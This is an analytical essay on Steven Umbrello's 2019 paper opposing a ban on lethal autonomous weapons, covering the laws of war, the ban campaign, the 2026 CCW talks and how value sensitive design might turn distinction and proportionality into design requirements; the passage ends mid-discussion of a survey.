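# Steven Umbrello's "Lethal Autonomous Weapons: Designing War Machines with Values" (2019)

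## What the paper proposes and the terms it uses

An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Governments have argued for more than a decade over whether to ban such weapons, restrict them, or leave them to the existing laws of war. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty. Its members agreed in November 2026 to keep talking until 2028, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

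Steven Umbrello, a philosopher, opposes a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In his five-page paper *Lethal Autonomous Weapons: Designing War Machines with Values* (2019), he proposes that states and arms makers agree on a common way of designing these weapons, so that the weapons follow the laws of war and armies' orders about when to shoot. He recommends value sensitive design, in which designers identify the values of the people a technology affects and build those values in from the early stages.

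*Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) appeared in *Delphi – Interdisciplinary Review of Emerging Technologies*, a journal that had started at the end of 2018. Delphi (2019) described its intended readers as academics, policy makers and businesses. Delphi lists the paper as volume 2 (2019), issue 1, pages 30–34. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, files its copy under volume 1, issue 2, but the publisher's reference is the one to use. Umbrello published the paper open access, under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse it with attribution.

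In 2019 Umbrello was a graduate student at the University of Turin and managing director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He still runs the institute and is now a research fellow at Turin, according to *Steven Umbrello*, his profile at the Dutch university federation 4TU. For several of the benefits he expects from autonomous weapons, he cites *The Future of War* (2019), an article he had just written with Torres and De Bellis.

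### Autonomous weapons and the rules of war

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war worldwide, explains how an autonomous weapon works. After a person switches it on, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radio signals. The weapon compares the readings with a stored "target profile", a general description of the kind of thing it should hit, and strikes if they match. One example is a loitering munition, a small flying bomb that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and dives on it. Whoever launched it chose the area and the kind of target, but probably doesn't know which radar it will hit, or exactly when and where.

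This definition is broad. The ICRC includes land mines and the close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and it doesn't require any artificial intelligence. It leaves out weapons that only steer themselves or lock on to a target that a person picked, as well as software that advises human decision-makers. The CCW GGE on LAWS, an expert group, uses similar wording in its working draft, *Rolling Text* (2025), which describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A system still fits this description if an operator sets the parameters of the target beforehand.

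Umbrello uses "LAWs" for lethal autonomous weapons but does not formally define the term. He describes targeting systems and mobile platforms that observe a battlefield in real time and attack "without human command-and-control", and he calls the drones that the United States flew over Iraq and Syria only semi-autonomous. He also says that nobody had yet used fully autonomous weapons in battle. Mines and missile-defence guns had already been used, so he must mean a narrower class, roughly machines that could take the place of soldiers. His statement is also dated. ABC News reports that activists now say armed drones able to strike on their own have been used in a few conflicts, though not widely.

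The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict, are the international rules on conduct in armed conflict. One of them protects anyone who is *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture. For example, nobody may shoot a soldier who has laid down his rifle and raised his hands, even though he was a lawful target seconds earlier.

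Two of these rules matter most for Umbrello's proposal. The first is distinction, the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. Applying it can require some knowledge of the situation. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective only while it is carrying them.

Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a mobile radar that its crew has parked beside an occupied apartment block. The commander has to estimate how many residents the strike would kill or injure and judge whether losing the radar would hurt the enemy enough to justify that harm. The commander makes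 this judgement before the attack, based on what they can reasonably foresee, including indirect harm such as the loss of a power supply.

Rules of engagement are orders from a state or military command that set when and how its forces may use force. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of the US Army's handbook for military lawyers, describes them as a mixture of law, national policy and the limits of a particular mission, so they can be stricter than the law. A government might forbid its forces to hit certain targets or use a certain weapon because it fears escalation or wants to influence world opinion. A unit abroad on a training exercise may have orders to fire only in self-defence. The US secretary of defense approves the American standing rules, commanders can add their own restrictions, and much of the text is secret.

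Umbrello pairs rules of engagement with the laws of war throughout and describes both as "governed at the international level". That description fits the laws of war, but not rules of engagement as American military lawyers use the term. A Cambridge University Press textbook chapter titled *Rules of Engagement* gives as an early example the order at the battle of Bunker Hill in 1775 not to shoot "until you see the whites of their eyes". It states that rules of engagement are not part of the law of armed conflict and that no multinational treaty covers them. Allied forces do sometimes agree on common rules, however.

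### The campaign for a ban

Umbrello names only one advocacy group, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Seven non-governmental organisations founded it in New York on 19 October 2012, with Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch as its first coordinator, according to Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*. It launched publicly in London in April 2013. At that point it demanded a preemptive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, according to its *First year of campaigning*.

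The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) told a committee of the UN General Assembly that the coalition had more than 130 member organisations in 60 countries by October 2019. By the Campaign's count, 30 states backed a ban by the end of that year, and more than 80 agreed on keeping some form of human control over the use of force.

In 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted a binding treaty against weapons that select and attack targets without "meaningful human control", its phrase for control that is more than a formality. Wareham made this demand at a CCW meeting in March, in the Campaign's *Statement on Options for Future Work* (2019). She also rejected weaker alternatives, including political declarations, guidelines, codes of conduct and collections of military best practice. Umbrello's shared design principles would be the kind of measure she rejected, unless a treaty made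 them binding.

In November, some months after Umbrello's paper came out, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots set out what the treaty should contain in *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019). States would accept a general obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. They would prohibit weapons that by their nature escape such control, such as systems too complex for their users to understand, and possibly all systems that select people as targets. Other weapons that pick targets from sensor data would stay legal under conditions, such as limits on how long and over what area they may operate. So even in 2019 the proposed "ban" covered only part of a broad class of weapons, with rules for the rest. The coalition now has more than 300 members and, on Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* page, asks for a treaty to "prohibit and regulate".

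### The argument, premise by premise

Umbrello doesn't number his steps, and some of them take up only a clause. Put in order, they run as follows.

1. States are developing autonomous weapons and will probably use them. Umbrello treats the development as a plain fact. He notes that no international framework governs these weapons, and he sees a "significant probability" that states which develop them will go on to use them. American drones show the attraction, in his view: they are cheap, effective and relatively precise, and they belong to a wider move away from large and indiscriminately destructive weapons. His footnote for the claim that states intend to use the weapons is a 2015 *Telegraph* article on national defence budgets.

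2. The weapons could reduce war crimes, casualties and trauma. Some atrocities come from what combat does to human minds, so fewer human soldiers should mean fewer atrocities. Fewer soldiers in the field also means fewer to be killed, and fewer who come home with post-traumatic stress; Umbrello extends this to drone pilots, who can suffer it without ever being near the fighting. More precise weapons could cause less indiscriminate harm. He adds a point about deterrence, that a state able to answer an attack with a swarm of such weapons gives its enemies a reason not to start. He expects only richer states to be able to afford any of this.

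3. A ban or moratorium would drive research out of sight. It "will only drive research into ungovernable and unmonitorable depths", he writes. He offers no example and no source for this.

4. Every technology carries values, whether or not anyone chose them. Umbrello takes this from the founders of value sensitive design, who deny that tools are neutral. The thought is easy to apply to a weapon. Someone has to fix how closely a sensor reading must match the target profile before the weapon fires, and a looser setting accepts more risk to bystanders in exchange for fewer missed targets. The setting expresses a view about what matters even if the engineer never thought of it that way. Hence Umbrello's claim that, whatever regulation exists, "certain values will nonetheless have to be codified" in the programming.

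5. Value sensitive design can turn the laws of war and rules of engagement into design requirements, meaning specifications precise enough for engineers to build to and test against. Umbrello prefers these existing rules to moral theories such as utilitarianism, which he thinks too complex to program, and he calls the rules "more than sufficient" to govern action on the battlefield. Proportionality is his example of a value that designers would have to translate into technical terms. He mentions it without working out the translation.

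Umbrello concludes that states should adopt a shared design method instead of banning autonomous weapons outright, and that adopting it would help make the weapons socially acceptable.

Premises 1 and 3 are the case against prohibition, because states will build the weapons anyway and a ban would only hide the work. Premise 4 rules out leaving design alone, since the weapons will embody somebody's values regardless, and premise 5 provides a way to choose them. A reader who rejected the benefits in premise 2 and thought autonomous weapons were a disaster could still accept the other four premises and want them designed as lawfully as possible. Umbrello needs the benefits for the more ambitious half of his conclusion, that the public should come to accept these weapons "as a preferable future fact of war".

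Umbrello calls the method a simple measure and a potential first step, and he concedes that not every autonomous weapon would follow the shared principles. He expects it would lead states to bring the new weapons under the statutes that already cover conventional ones, and those statutes include penalties for violations.

### What Umbrello concedes and sets aside

In his abstract, Umbrello calls the philosophical arguments for adopting autonomous weapons "prima facie insufficient" (not enough at first sight) and says that value sensitive design can "actualise" them. He never says what the arguments lack, but the most natural reading is that the benefits in premise 2 are conditional. Replacing soldiers with machines reduces war crimes only if the machines obey the rules that soldiers break, and the argument for replacement doesn't ensure that anyone will build them that way. Value sensitive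 design is supposed to fill that gap. Umbrello also calls the crudest argument on his own side, that fewer soldiers in the field means less risk to soldiers, "overly reductive".

Umbrello writes that asking investors and armed forces to put abstract ethics ahead of profit or military advantage "seems unlikely to achieve much", so someone will have to work out which policies would make it in their interest to use the method. He leaves this to future research.

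The largest question Umbrello sets aside is whether the weapons can do what the rules require. Opponents doubt that a machine can tell a combatant from a civilian or recognise a surrendering soldier. Umbrello doesn't dispute the difficulty, and says that both sides acknowledge the present technical limits. He proposes to "bracket technical feasibility" to look at the benefits, and asks the reader to imagine a future in which engineers have solved the problem. Even then, he argues, designers would need a principled way to decide which values to build into the weapon and how to do so.

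## The case against a ban, and the replies

Most of the benefits that Umbrello claims for autonomous weapons come from *The Future of War*, which *AI & Society* accepted in January 2019. Some of its passages reappear almost word for word in the later Delphi paper. *The Future of War* goes much further, though, and concludes that once these weapons are good enough, armies should fight with nothing else and should also take human soldiers off the battlefield.

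Part of the case against a ban is that soldiers tire and shoot less accurately, besides committing atrocities under stress. A machine doesn't tire, and it has no wish to survive or grudge against an enemy's culture. Umbrello and colleagues quote the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who is pessimistic about reforming soldiers, because they have slaughtered civilians for millennia, but more hopeful about robots.

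This is plausible for crimes that come from a breakdown of discipline, but much less so for crimes that a government orders. At present, a government that wants a village destroyed must find soldiers willing to do it, and some will refuse or talk afterwards. Umbrello and his co-authors would answer that they only want weapons programmed to obey the laws of war. But the government giving the order would usually control the programming too.

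### The argument that only androids can be ethical

To get from "machines might behave better" to "only machines should fight", Umbrello and colleagues borrow an argument from Joseph Nadeau's paper *Only Androids Can Be Ethical*. They set it out in five steps:

1. An agent is responsible for an action only if it acts with free will.
2. An action is free only if the agent had one or more reasons for it beforehand.
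3. Humans almost never act on reasons they had beforehand.
4. A robot built on a theorem prover (a program that derives conclusions from premises), a neural network or both does decide on prior reasons.
5. So only androids, and not humans, can act ethically.

The third and fourth steps are the weakest, and they are hard to defend together. The evidence for the third is psychological work suggesting that people make up reasons for their actions afterwards. At most, this shows that people are often wrong about their reasons. A soldier who holds fire because of his training may explain his decision badly and still have had a good reason for it.

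The fourth step depends on a very broad notion of a reason. A theorem prover works from premises that someone could read, but a neural network works from millions of numerical weights, which the paper accepts as reasons even when nobody can say what the reason was. If such weights count as reasons, then whatever happens in a soldier's brain before he fires should count too, and the third step fails. If a reason has to be something the agent understands and considers, the neural network probably doesn't have any, and the fourth step fails.

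The conclusion wouldn't follow even if all four steps were true. The first two give only necessary conditions for freedom and responsibility, so a robot could have prior reasons and still be neither free nor responsible. The third step allows exceptions, which means that humans can sometimes act ethically. The authors also say that the conclusion places a moral obligation on lawmakers and the rest of society, but according to that same conclusion, these people are incapable of acting ethically.

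In a footnote to the same paper, the authors define an "ethical" weapon pragmatically, as one that complies with the laws of war and rules of engagement, which makes most of this argument unnecessary. By that standard free will doesn't matter, and a soldier who follows the rules is as ethical as a robot that does. The argument from practical benefits therefore doesn't depend on Nadeau's, and Umbrello leaves him out of the Delphi paper.

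Umbrello also leaves out a more useful point from *The Future of War*, which opposes a blanket ban but supports selective ones. He and his colleagues would prohibit any autonomous weapon that lacks agreed moral programming or judges targets less well than a human. They suggest writing this into a new protocol to the CCW, and pressuring and sanctioning states that ignore it. Because they also say that the technology of the time could not reliably tell combatants from civilians, their proposal would have outlawed the weapons they were discussing until the technology improved. The Delphi paper, published within months, proposes shared design principles but no prohibition on any type of weapon.

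### War made easier, and the problem of telling people apart

Umbrello and colleagues fairly state one objection to their own view: autonomous weapons would be cheap, effective, precise and expendable, so leaders might go to war more readily. They reply that ethical weapons would, almost by definition, not extend a war beyond its initial scope. That doesn't answer the objection, which is about starting wars. The laws of war that these weapons would follow govern how armies fight and apply equally to both sides, whoever started the war, so an army could use the weapons in an invasion without breaking any of those laws.

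Whether autonomous weapons would save lives overall depends partly on how much more common they would make war. If they cut deaths in the average war by a third but made wars 50% more common, the total number of deaths would stay the same. Nobody knows the real figures, but Umbrello counts only the lives saved within each war.

*The Future of War* responds to the doubt that machines can tell civilians from combatants by predicting that recognition software will match and then surpass people. Nathan Wood, who studies military ethics at Hamburg University of Technology, gives a better answer in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), because his doesn't depend on future technology. He argues that distinction is a duty of the people who attack, not a property of their weapons. A hand grenade can't tell a soldier from a nurse either, and the law places the duty not to attack nurses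 on the person who throws it.

The law protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", and Wood points out that this requires a visible sign, such as raised hands or a white flag. Some existing systems can already recognise such signs, so surrender may not be the especially hard case it is supposed to be for machines that can't read intentions. Wounded soldiers are a harder case. The law protects those whom an attacker *should* recognise as out of the fight, which depends on the information reasonably available. It expects more of infantry clearing a trench, who can hear a man screaming, than of the pilot of a fast jet, who can't. Wood would judge an autonomous weapon in the same way, by its sensors and its distance from the fighting.

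Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city. Five to ten civilians work there as cleaners and secretaries, and the office block next door holds a few dozen people during the day. Wood stipulates that the target is valuable enough to make up to twenty civilian deaths proportionate. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which will kill everyone in the building, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. The drone will sometimes mistake a mop for a rifle or a telephone for a pistol, and the attacker expects it to kill three to five civilians. Wood concludes that using the drone is lawful. He thinks using the bomb instead would be illegal, because the law also requires attackers to minimise harm to civilians.

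The comparison is awkward because the drone aims at the cleaner, whereas the bomb kills him only because he is there. Wood replies that a drone doesn't "attack" anyone in the legal sense. It executes a process, and the only attacker is the person who sent it, whose target is the command centre. This is consistent, but it means that as long as the commander picks a lawful place and can roughly predict the errors, shooting a cleaner on purpose becomes a matter of proportionality, and the flat rule against targeting civilians hardly applies inside the building. Someone who thinks this rule should apply to each shot won't accept the example. The numbers are also very convenient, because they depend on the attacker knowing the drone's error rate in a building it has never entered.

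Wood does defeat the claim that no autonomous weapon could ever comply with distinction. Most such weapons now in use or development are built to hit equipment, and a warship or an incoming missile is hard to confuse with anything civilian. He accepts that some deployments would be illegal, and that a weapon without limits on time or area could put many people at risk. He also accepts that in wars without uniforms a machine would struggle to notice that someone is acting as a lookout or calling in mortar fire by phone. None of this helps Umbrello's particular proposal much. If distinction is the commander's job, restricting where and when commanders use a weapon matters more than building the law into the machine.

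An objection from human dignity would remain even if the sensors were perfect. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots rejects the automation of killing as such and speaks of "digital dehumanisation". A weapon that only ever hit enemy soldiers would still kill each of them because sensor readings matched a profile, without any person having decided about him. Umbrello can't set this objection aside by assuming that engineers will solve the technical problems, and neither of his 2019 papers answers it.

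A decent reply is that an artillery crew firing at map coordinates doesn't decide about individuals either. But somebody did decide to shell that position that afternoon. With an autonomous weapon, the human decision may be hours old and cover anyone of a certain description within several kilometres. The disagreement is then about how specific a human decision to kill has to be. A weapon confined to one trench for ten minutes looks much more like artillery than one that roams a province for a week does.

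### Deterrence with a weapon that obeys the law

Both 2019 papers present the case for deterrence as one state's warning to its enemy that it will answer a first strike by releasing a swarm to wreck infrastructure, "poison your streams, set fire to your farms", destroy armies and assassinate leaders. Umbrello and colleagues add the risk researcher Seth Baum's idea that such a threat could replace nuclear deterrence without risking a nuclear winter, the global crop failure that could follow a nuclear war.

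The law of war allows a state to destroy an enemy's army but mostly forbids attacking its water and farms. Article 54 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the modern laws of war, forbids attacking crops, farmland, drinking water and other things civilians need to survive, when the purpose is to deny them food or water. It makes exceptions, such as for food that only soldiers eat, but it also forbids attacking protected things in reprisal, which is what the imagined state is threatening. The Hague Regulations of 1907 already prohibited poison in war. The United States and Israel have not ratified the 1977 protocol, but the Red Cross considers the protection of food and water binding on every state by custom.

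The weapon Umbrello wants could not carry out the threat he describes. If its designers succeed in building the laws of war into it, it will not burn the farms. The enemy would know this, especially since *The Future of War* recommends that states develop these weapons openly. The owner might keep the ability to switch off the restrictions, which would make the threat credible again, but then nobody could rely on the weapon to obey the law.

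Umbrello could drop the streams and farms from his argument. A swarm able to destroy an invading army would still make an invader hesitate, and it could do so lawfully. But this benefit is more modest, because a weapon limited to lawful targets can't replace nuclear deterrence, which works by threatening devastation far beyond the battlefield.

### Would a ban do any good?

Umbrello was right that states would keep developing autonomous weapons. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, describes growing alarm over their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. But this doesn't show that a ban would do no good, because a treaty that some states ignore might still reduce the number of weapons, make them harder to buy, or raise the political cost of using them. Umbrello needs a further reason to think that a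 ban would fail, and the one he gives in the Delphi paper is that it would drive research underground.

In a famous example, the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned developing and producing such weapons but had no inspectors, and then secretly did both on an enormous scale. Boris Yeltsin admitted this in 1992.

Other bans have gone differently. In 1995 the members of the CCW adopted a protocol against lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. It bans using or transferring them but not researching them, so it gave researchers no reason to work in secret. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines does ban development and production, but it also requires members to report their stockpiles every year and destroy them. Among members, the ban made mines easier to monitor. When Poland, Finland and the Baltic states decided in 2025 that they might need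 mines against Russia, they withdrew openly by giving formal notice.

These few cases suggest that secrecy depends on what a treaty forbids and how compliance is checked. Umbrello's worry is more serious for autonomous weapons than for mines, because the forbidden part may be software. An update could make a remotely piloted drone autonomous without changing how it looks from outside. But this is equally a problem for his own proposal, since an inspector who can't see the code can't confirm that it follows shared design principles. It is also a problem for the selective prohibitions he had defended with Torres and De Bellis, though the three of them didn't expect those to push research into secrecy.

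In his foreword to Umbrello's later book *Designed for Death*, the military ethicist and former officer Jai Galliott gives another reason to expect a ban to fail. He argues that only states that never meant to build autonomous weapons would sign a complete ban, while the major powers would carry on developing them. He says the treaty would be "virtue signalling" and would leave a range of weapons ungoverned.

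The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, which partly supports Galliott's argument, but all three accepted the protocol on blinding lasers. Those lasers were probably much easier to give up because they are a single niche weapon, while autonomy is useful in almost every kind of weapon. Galliott's last point is overstated, though. A state that refuses to sign a new treaty is still bound by the existing laws of war. And a government that would reject a treaty to avoid being constrained has little reason to accept a common design method, unless the method is much less restrictive.

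### What the Red Cross and the campaigners ask for now

Galliott and Umbrello both argue against a complete ban, but the main advocates of a treaty want a narrower one. The ICRC (2026) wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those that target human beings directly. It would allow the rest under strict limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of their use. Armies could use them only where no civilians are present, and a person would have to be able to supervise them, intervene in time and switch them off.

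Stop Killer Robots, as the Campaign now calls itself, wants much the same structure. It would ban weapons that don't allow meaningful human control and all weapons that use sensors to target people, and it would regulate the others. The ban on targeting people was only a possibility in 2019.

Little of the conflict with Umbrello remains for weapons aimed at equipment. An air-defence gun that shuts down after an hour and fires only at missiles satisfies the Red Cross. Somebody has to design those limits into the gun, and value sensitive design could be a way to do it. Umbrello would still disagree with the Red Cross about making the limits legally binding, if he holds to the Delphi paper's preference for design principles over prohibitions.

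Umbrello's argument conflicts completely with the Red Cross rule against weapons aimed at people. He expects fewer atrocities and less trauma because machines will replace soldiers, but a machine that may only shoot at radars and tanks can't replace infantry. The Red Cross rule about civilians also removes most of the situations in which a weapon would need to tell them from combatants. Wood's drone in the command centre would break both rules, so anyone who finds his example convincing has a reason to think that the Red Cross position would sometimes lead to civilian deaths. The best answer is that a simple rule against machines targeting people is easier to check and harder to abuse than the attacker's own judgement about error rates. In 2021, Umbrello returned to the question of what a ban should cover.

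### The talks of November 2026

The CCW's 128 parties, who must all agree to any decision, tried to settle some of this at a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. According to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, they agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. The text uses "elaborate" because some countries had objected to "negotiate".

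The agreement leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. The News International reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a similar count from halfway through the week. The organisation also counts 163 states in favour of a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, but voting for a resolution commits a state to much less than signing a treaty.

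*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes the Swiss foreign ministry as calling the mandate a significant step forward. Stop Killer Robots called it watered down. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told AFP that the next two years should establish which weapons the laws of war already allow states to forbid and which they can regulate. The Red Cross and the campaigners want this two-part structure, but it may not have legal force.

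The split in Geneva fits Galliott's prediction fairly well, since several of the states most able to build these weapons are resisting binding rules. Some observers now want to leave the CCW and negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of the mine ban did in the 1990s. That would probably produce a stronger treaty, but fewer of the major military powers would join it. If they stay, Russia or the United States can block anything it dislikes, and the likelier result is a weaker text that both can accept.

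## Turning the laws of war into design requirements

Engineers will go on choosing sensors and writing targeting software whatever states agree in Geneva by 2028, and Umbrello's proposal is about those choices. It depends on the claims that a weapon embodies values whether or not anyone chose them, and that value sensitive design can build in the values found in the laws of war and rules of engagement.

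The first claim is easy to defend. Boshuijzen-van Burken (2023), who studies military technology at the University of New South Wales, illustrates it with the safety catch on a gun. Some rifles, such as the M16, have a separate lever that the user must move before firing. Glock pistols build the safety into the trigger instead, which still prevents accidental shots but removes a delay. That helps the shooter and puts the person being aimed at in more danger. Designers can also build in values by accident. Zoom's virtual backgrounds let people hide a shabby room from colleagues, but the software couldn't always detect enough contrast between darker skin and the wall behind it, so parts of some users disappeared from the image.

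Umbrello's argument here requires only that design choices favour some people over others, which they clearly do, but it doesn't follow that the law can settle those choices.

### The method, and what Umbrello puts into it

Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn developed value sensitive design in the 1990s for computer systems. They wanted designers to consider both direct stakeholders, who use a technology, and indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it. Ilse Verdiesen, a major in the Dutch army, proposed the method for autonomous weapons before Umbrello did. She counts the armed forces and the government as direct stakeholders. Her indirect stakeholders include residents of conflict areas, the general public, engineers and campaign groups.

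The method has three parts, and designers are meant to go back and forth between them. In the conceptual investigation, they work out who the stakeholders are, which values are involved and what to do when values conflict. Umbrello deals with this briefly, taking the values from the laws of war and rules of engagement and describing the stakeholders as "primarily military".

In the empirical investigation, researchers normally use interviews, surveys or observation to find out how people rank these values when they can't have all of them. Umbrello doesn't mention consulting anyone. His designers instead study current manufacturing practices and regulations, look for problems where artificial intelligence meets other technologies such as nanotechnology, and test whether the conceptual work holds up in real applications.

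In the technical investigation, designers examine how particular features support or obstruct the values, and build features that support them. Umbrello lists this investigation but doesn't carry it out. This is a serious gap in a paper about turning values into design requirements, because that work would happen at this stage.

Verdiesen at least sketches it, using a "value hierarchy", a diagram devised by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel with a value at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. She starts with accountability and derives the norm that people should be able to see how the weapon reached a decision. This leads to requirements such as storing the sensor images and displaying the weapon's estimate of civilian harm from each possible attack. She also wants investigators, for example at a war crimes tribunal, to be able to download any changes the weapon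 has made to its own algorithm through learning.

Engineers could build most of this, although her further requirement of a screen that shows the algorithm in readable form would be very hard to meet for a neural network. But accountability is a convenient choice of value, because it mostly requires good records and doesn't determine when the weapon should fire.

Umbrello starts from law instead of a moral theory because utilitarianism and its rivals are hard to program, and because the legal rules already exist and are widely accepted. The second reason is a good one, since a Chinese designer and an American designer who disagree about Kant can both consult the Geneva Conventions. The first is weaker, because some of the legal rules require moral judgements that are just as hard to program.

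### Distinction as a setting on a detector

Suppose engineers want a weapon to comply with the principle of distinction, so they give it a detector that examines everyone in an area and flags those it classifies as combatants. The area contains 50 combatants and 950 civilians. At a looser setting, the detector finds 90% of the combatants and wrongly flags 2% of the civilians. At a stricter setting, it finds 70% of the combatants and wrongly flags 0.5% of the civilians. These numbers are hypothetical.

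| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Combatants flagged | 45 | 35 |
| Combatants missed | 5 | 15 |
| Civilians wrongly flagged | 19 | about 5 |
| Civilians as a share of everyone flagged | 30% | 12% |

At the looser setting, almost a third of the people flagged are civilians, even with an error rate of only 2%, because civilians far outnumber combatants. The stricter setting flags about 14 fewer civilians and ten fewer combatants.

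"Obey distinction" doesn't settle which of these settings to use. Read literally, it forbids both, because either could flag a civilian, and the only setting sure never to do so is one that never flags anybody. Additional Protocol I says that attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Noto La Diega (2018), in *The Artificial Conscience of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, reports that some scholars want to program this as a default, so that the weapon holds its fire whenever there is doubt. He objects that this would make the weapons much less useful. A more basic problem is that a detector's output is always somewhat uncertain, so somebody has to decide how much doubt is too much, and the protocol doesn't give a figure.

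Umbrello could borrow a standard from *The Future of War* and require the weapon to judge targets at least as well as a human. Soldiers also make both kinds of error, so this standard only helps if someone has already decided how to weigh one against the other. For example, a soldier might find 80% of the combatants and wrongly flag 1% of the civilians. The looser setting would find more combatants than this soldier but wrongly flag more civilians, while the stricter setting would find fewer combatants and wrongly flag fewer civilians.

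The right setting also depends on where the weapon is used. If half of the 1,000 people were combatants, the looser setting would flag 450 combatants and 10 civilians. If only five were combatants, it would flag four or five of them and about 20 civilians. The same software could be acceptable at a front line and appalling in a market, so the requirement would have to state where commanders may use the weapon. The Red Cross wants something close to this, and engineers can't settle it by themselves. Real detectors are also unlikely to keep the same error rates in a new place, especially if they learn from data. In 2021 Umbrello helped to revise the method for machine learning.

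Still, distinction can be written as a design requirement that engineers could build to and inspectors could check, such as "Flag no more than 0.5% of civilians in this test, and attack only in areas like the one tested." But the 0.5% comes from a decision about acceptable risk that somebody has to make and defend.

### Why proportionality is harder

Distinction can be tested because there is usually a fact about who was a combatant. Testers could fill a training ground with actors and count the detector's mistakes. Whether civilian harm would be excessive is a judgement, so testers have no correct answers to check the weapon against. They could compare its output with the judgements of experienced commanders, but where commanders disagree, the testers would have to decide whose judgement to accept.

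The two sides of the comparison also have no common unit. Noto La Diega points out that engineers could easily program a weapon to fire if there are fewer than ten children near a terrorist. But nobody has the standing to decide, once and for all, that killing nine children is acceptable. He asks who would choose the values for a decision about killing 600 civilians to hit 14 al-Qaeda leaders.

The weapon's sensors also can't detect much of the relevant information. A camera might count the people in a street, but not those asleep in an apartment block. It also can't show why destroying a particular radar matters today, which depends on the commander's plan, the enemy's reserves and what other units are about to do.

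One solution is to leave the judgement with the commander, who decides before launch how many civilian deaths the target could justify. The weapon then calls off any attack if its estimate of civilian deaths exceeds that limit. Noto La Diega rejects such advance assessments because he thinks autonomy by definition excludes people from selecting targets. His definition is too strict, because under the Red Cross definition a weapon can still be autonomous when a person fixes the area and type of target.

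A better objection is that the commander's judgement can become outdated. Suppose that at nine o'clock she accepts up to three civilian deaths because an air raid depends on destroying the radar, and at ten headquarters cancels the raid. The weapon is still circling with a limit of three, although the attack may no longer justify any deaths. Engineers could make the limit expire after half an hour, or require a radio link so that she can change it. These requirements are sensible, but they keep a person's judgement up to date, and the weapon still doesn't judge proportionality itself.

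Umbrello describes programming the law as only an initial step, so he can accept that much of this work remains. The need for that work is harder to reconcile with his claim that the existing rules are "more than sufficient" to govern what happens on the battlefield, if he means that they are sufficient as instructions for a machine.

### What the law already does

Umbrello also favors programming the laws of war and rules of engagement into weapons because doing so would bring the weapons under "an umbrella of international governance". He seems to be mistaken about the law here.

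The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. Additional Protocol I places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack" (quoted by Noto La Diega), and software doesn't plan or decide in this sense. A commander who launches a weapon has the same obligations whether or not its code contains legal rules. The protocol also requires states to review new weapons for compliance. Even Russia, which opposed a ban, accepted in a November 2017 statement that humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons.

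A shared design standard would therefore not extend the law to anything new. It might make violations rarer, or easier to investigate if the weapons kept the records Verdiesen describes. That is a decent argument for a standard, but it differs from Umbrello's. It also doesn't settle who should answer for an unlawful strike that nobody intended, a question Umbrello takes up in his later papers.

Rules of engagement help even less with international governance because they are largely national orders. Two armies could each program their own rules faithfully and end up with weapons that behave quite differently. Some of these orders would be easy to program, such as a ban on striking across a border, which can be marked on a map. But the orders change from mission to mission, so commanders would need to be able to edit the weapon's settings, and this would usually let them remove restrictions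 as well. Allies with common rules could share their settings, but this wouldn't create a standard for their enemies.

### Whose values count

Boshuijzen-van Burken defends value sensitive design for autonomous weapons, and the Australian government funded her work through a defence research centre. But she thinks Umbrello undermines his own promise of social acceptance by consulting mainly military stakeholders. If the public is supposed to accept these weapons, one would expect the designers to include the public's values.

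Umbrello could reply, in part, that he writes "primarily" military, not exclusively, and that he wants design principles to reflect the values of the international community. The laws of war exist largely to protect civilians, so a designer who starts from them has already given civilians some weight. But the law doesn't specify the detector's setting, so the people whom the designers consult will determine it. Soldiers who may have to fight the ten extra combatants have a reason to prefer the looser setting.

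Soldiers would not necessarily be more permissive, though. Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum (2019), in *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, surveyed 239 people at the Dutch defence ministry, 149 military and 90 civilian. A separate study used a non-Dutch sample of 294 civilians from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

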